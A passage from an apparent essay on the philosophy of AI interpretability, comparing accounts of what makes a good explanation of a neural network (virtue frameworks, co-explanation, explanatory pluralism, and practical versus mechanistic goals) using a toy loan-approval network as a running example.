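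Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the framework to grade four methods by how well each takes the virtues into account. Clustering similar inputs or activations simplifies a network's behavior but doesn't show causes. Sparse autoencoders reward accuracy and simplicity, but researchers can add more features without clear justification. Circuit researchers test their claims with interventions, but usually study one circuit at a time and have few general laws about which circuits to expect. Compact proofs do best because they reward accuracy and brevity together, although nobody knows how to get informative proofs for much larger models.

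These grades are judgments based on a published rubric, not measurements. The comparison is also somewhat uneven because the other three methods produce explanations, while compact proofs only evaluate explanations found by other means.

Defenders of other accounts could object to the framework at both stages. The explanation "Adding the same sum to income and debt never changes a decision" is simple and true of any network that computes the same function, but it doesn't trace causes step by step. The framework would reject it as a mechanistic explanation before considering its simplicity. Rejecting it is reasonable for a field that studies mechanisms, but doing so can't show that other explanations of networks are worse.

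A unificationist could object to how the framework measures unification. For observed data, the measure is called co-explanation. It compares the probability an explanation gives to all the observations together with the product of the probabilities it gives to each one:

co-explanation = log [P(all observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E)]

Suppose we know two applicants' incomes and debts, and the bank refuses both. The subtraction rule gives each refusal a probability of 1 and both together a probability of 1, so its co-explanation is log 1 = 0. The vague claim that the bank is equally likely to refuse everyone today or approve everyone gives each refusal a probability of ½ and both together a probability of ½. That is twice the product of the separate probabilities, ¼, so its co-explanation is 1 bit. The vague claim therefore scores higher than the exact rule, which scores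 the same as the complete record of the network's calculation. The rule is much more accurate than the vague claim, but the co-explanation formula doesn't capture what Kitcher meant by deriving many facts from one pattern.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also let researchers weigh the virtues according to their goals, so two researchers with different goals could apply the framework correctly and still prefer different explanations.

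### One standard or several?

Pluralists accept that there are several kinds of good explanation. Räz's *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (2024) proposes classifying explanations by what they explain and what they use to explain it. One type uses a trained model to explain a single output, while another uses the model and its training procedure to explain the whole input-output function. Räz also points out that a contrastive question can compare models. An applicant who was refused a loan might ask why the bank used this network rather than one that would have approved it, and no counterfactual about income or debt would answer that question.

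Räz holds that an explanation has to be based on facts and that people have to be able to grasp it. Satisfying someone isn't enough, and neither is fitting a philosophical account, since philosophers disagree about what makes an explanation good. Räz hopes that researchers can find a limited set of reasonable questions and acceptable answers to each, but acknowledges that nobody has done so yet.

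Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four types by how people should evaluate them. For the loan network, they might look like this:

| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | To find what in the model led to an output | The surplus unit had a value of only 1. |
| Expectation | To describe how the model generally behaves | More debt never raises the score. |
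| Explication | To help a particular person understand | You owe slightly too much for your income. |
| Role | To justify using the model in its social setting | A loan officer reviews every appeal. |

Yao gives none of these types priority, but requires an explanation written for a particular person to match what the model computes. This requirement still gives diagnosis a special status, because a wrong diagnosis can make the other explanations wrong, but a badly written letter to the applicant doesn't change the diagnosis. Yao also classifies LIME and Shapley values as diagnostic. They can diagnose which inputs affected an output, but not how the network processed those inputs, since networks A and B have the same Shapley values.

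In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge combine pluralism with a common test. They require each method to give similar explanations for similar models or cases, and different explanations for different ones. Methods that pass must then agree with one another if they share a goal. Some popular methods fail the first requirement. In one experiment, maps of the important parts of an image looked strikingly similar for trained networks and untrained ones with random weights. In another, shifting all the input data by a constant changed the maps but not the network's predictions.

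Schuster and Boge's test depends on what counts as similar. They suggest that researchers can usually compare models by their outputs, but networks A and B have identical outputs. A method that correctly described the networks' different hidden units would then fail the test, because it would explain similar models differently. Schuster and Boge also allow measures that take account of a network's architecture, which would solve this problem. But researchers would have to decide that the internal computation matters before they could use the test.

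The requirement of a shared goal has a similar problem when the goal is as broad as "explain this decision", because LIME and Shapley values can give debt opposite signs and both be right. The requirement is reasonable for a more precise goal, such as "show how one more unit of debt would change the score".

Räz cites Juan Durán's argument that scientific XAI needs a unified picture of explanation. The distinction Mittelstadt describes, between whether an explanation is causally valid and whether it is meaningful to its audience, could support a single standard. Pragmatists reply that an explanation must be meaningful to its audience to be good.

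Pluralism deals well with the conflict between Shapley values and counterfactuals because they answer different questions. But the full list of weights and the subtraction rule are both true, and both can answer the question of why the bank refused this applicant, so pluralism deals less well with their conflict. Calling one of them better requires a reason that doesn't depend on which question is asked.

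### Whole mechanisms or useful results?

Interpretability researchers have to make a similar choice when they set their goals. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of a network's computation, and they divide up all its parameters to get one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations should aim at truth, and they expect true explanations to help people monitor, steer and debug AI systems. They also warn that a plausible explanation may not match anything inside the model, which gives researchers a reason to check the model's mechanisms.

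Other researchers judge progress by what they can do with an explanation. Sam Marks argued in 2025 for using practical applications to validate interpretability research. *Evaluating Explanations* treats this usefulness as one kind of fruitfulness, and lists attempts to use sparse features to remove knowledge from models or build more reliable classifiers. It also cites AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering language models.

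A practical test makes it harder for researchers to fool themselves, but failing one doesn't show that an explanation is false. Someone could describe every unit in network A correctly and still find it easier to change the bank's decisions by lowering the cutoff from 2 to 1. Passing a test doesn't show that an explanation is true either, because the bank could lower the cutoff successfully without knowing anything about the hidden units.

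The choice of task can also change the result. The interpretability tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested didn't help predict a model's behavior, although such tools had helped other researchers find behaviors deliberately trained into models.
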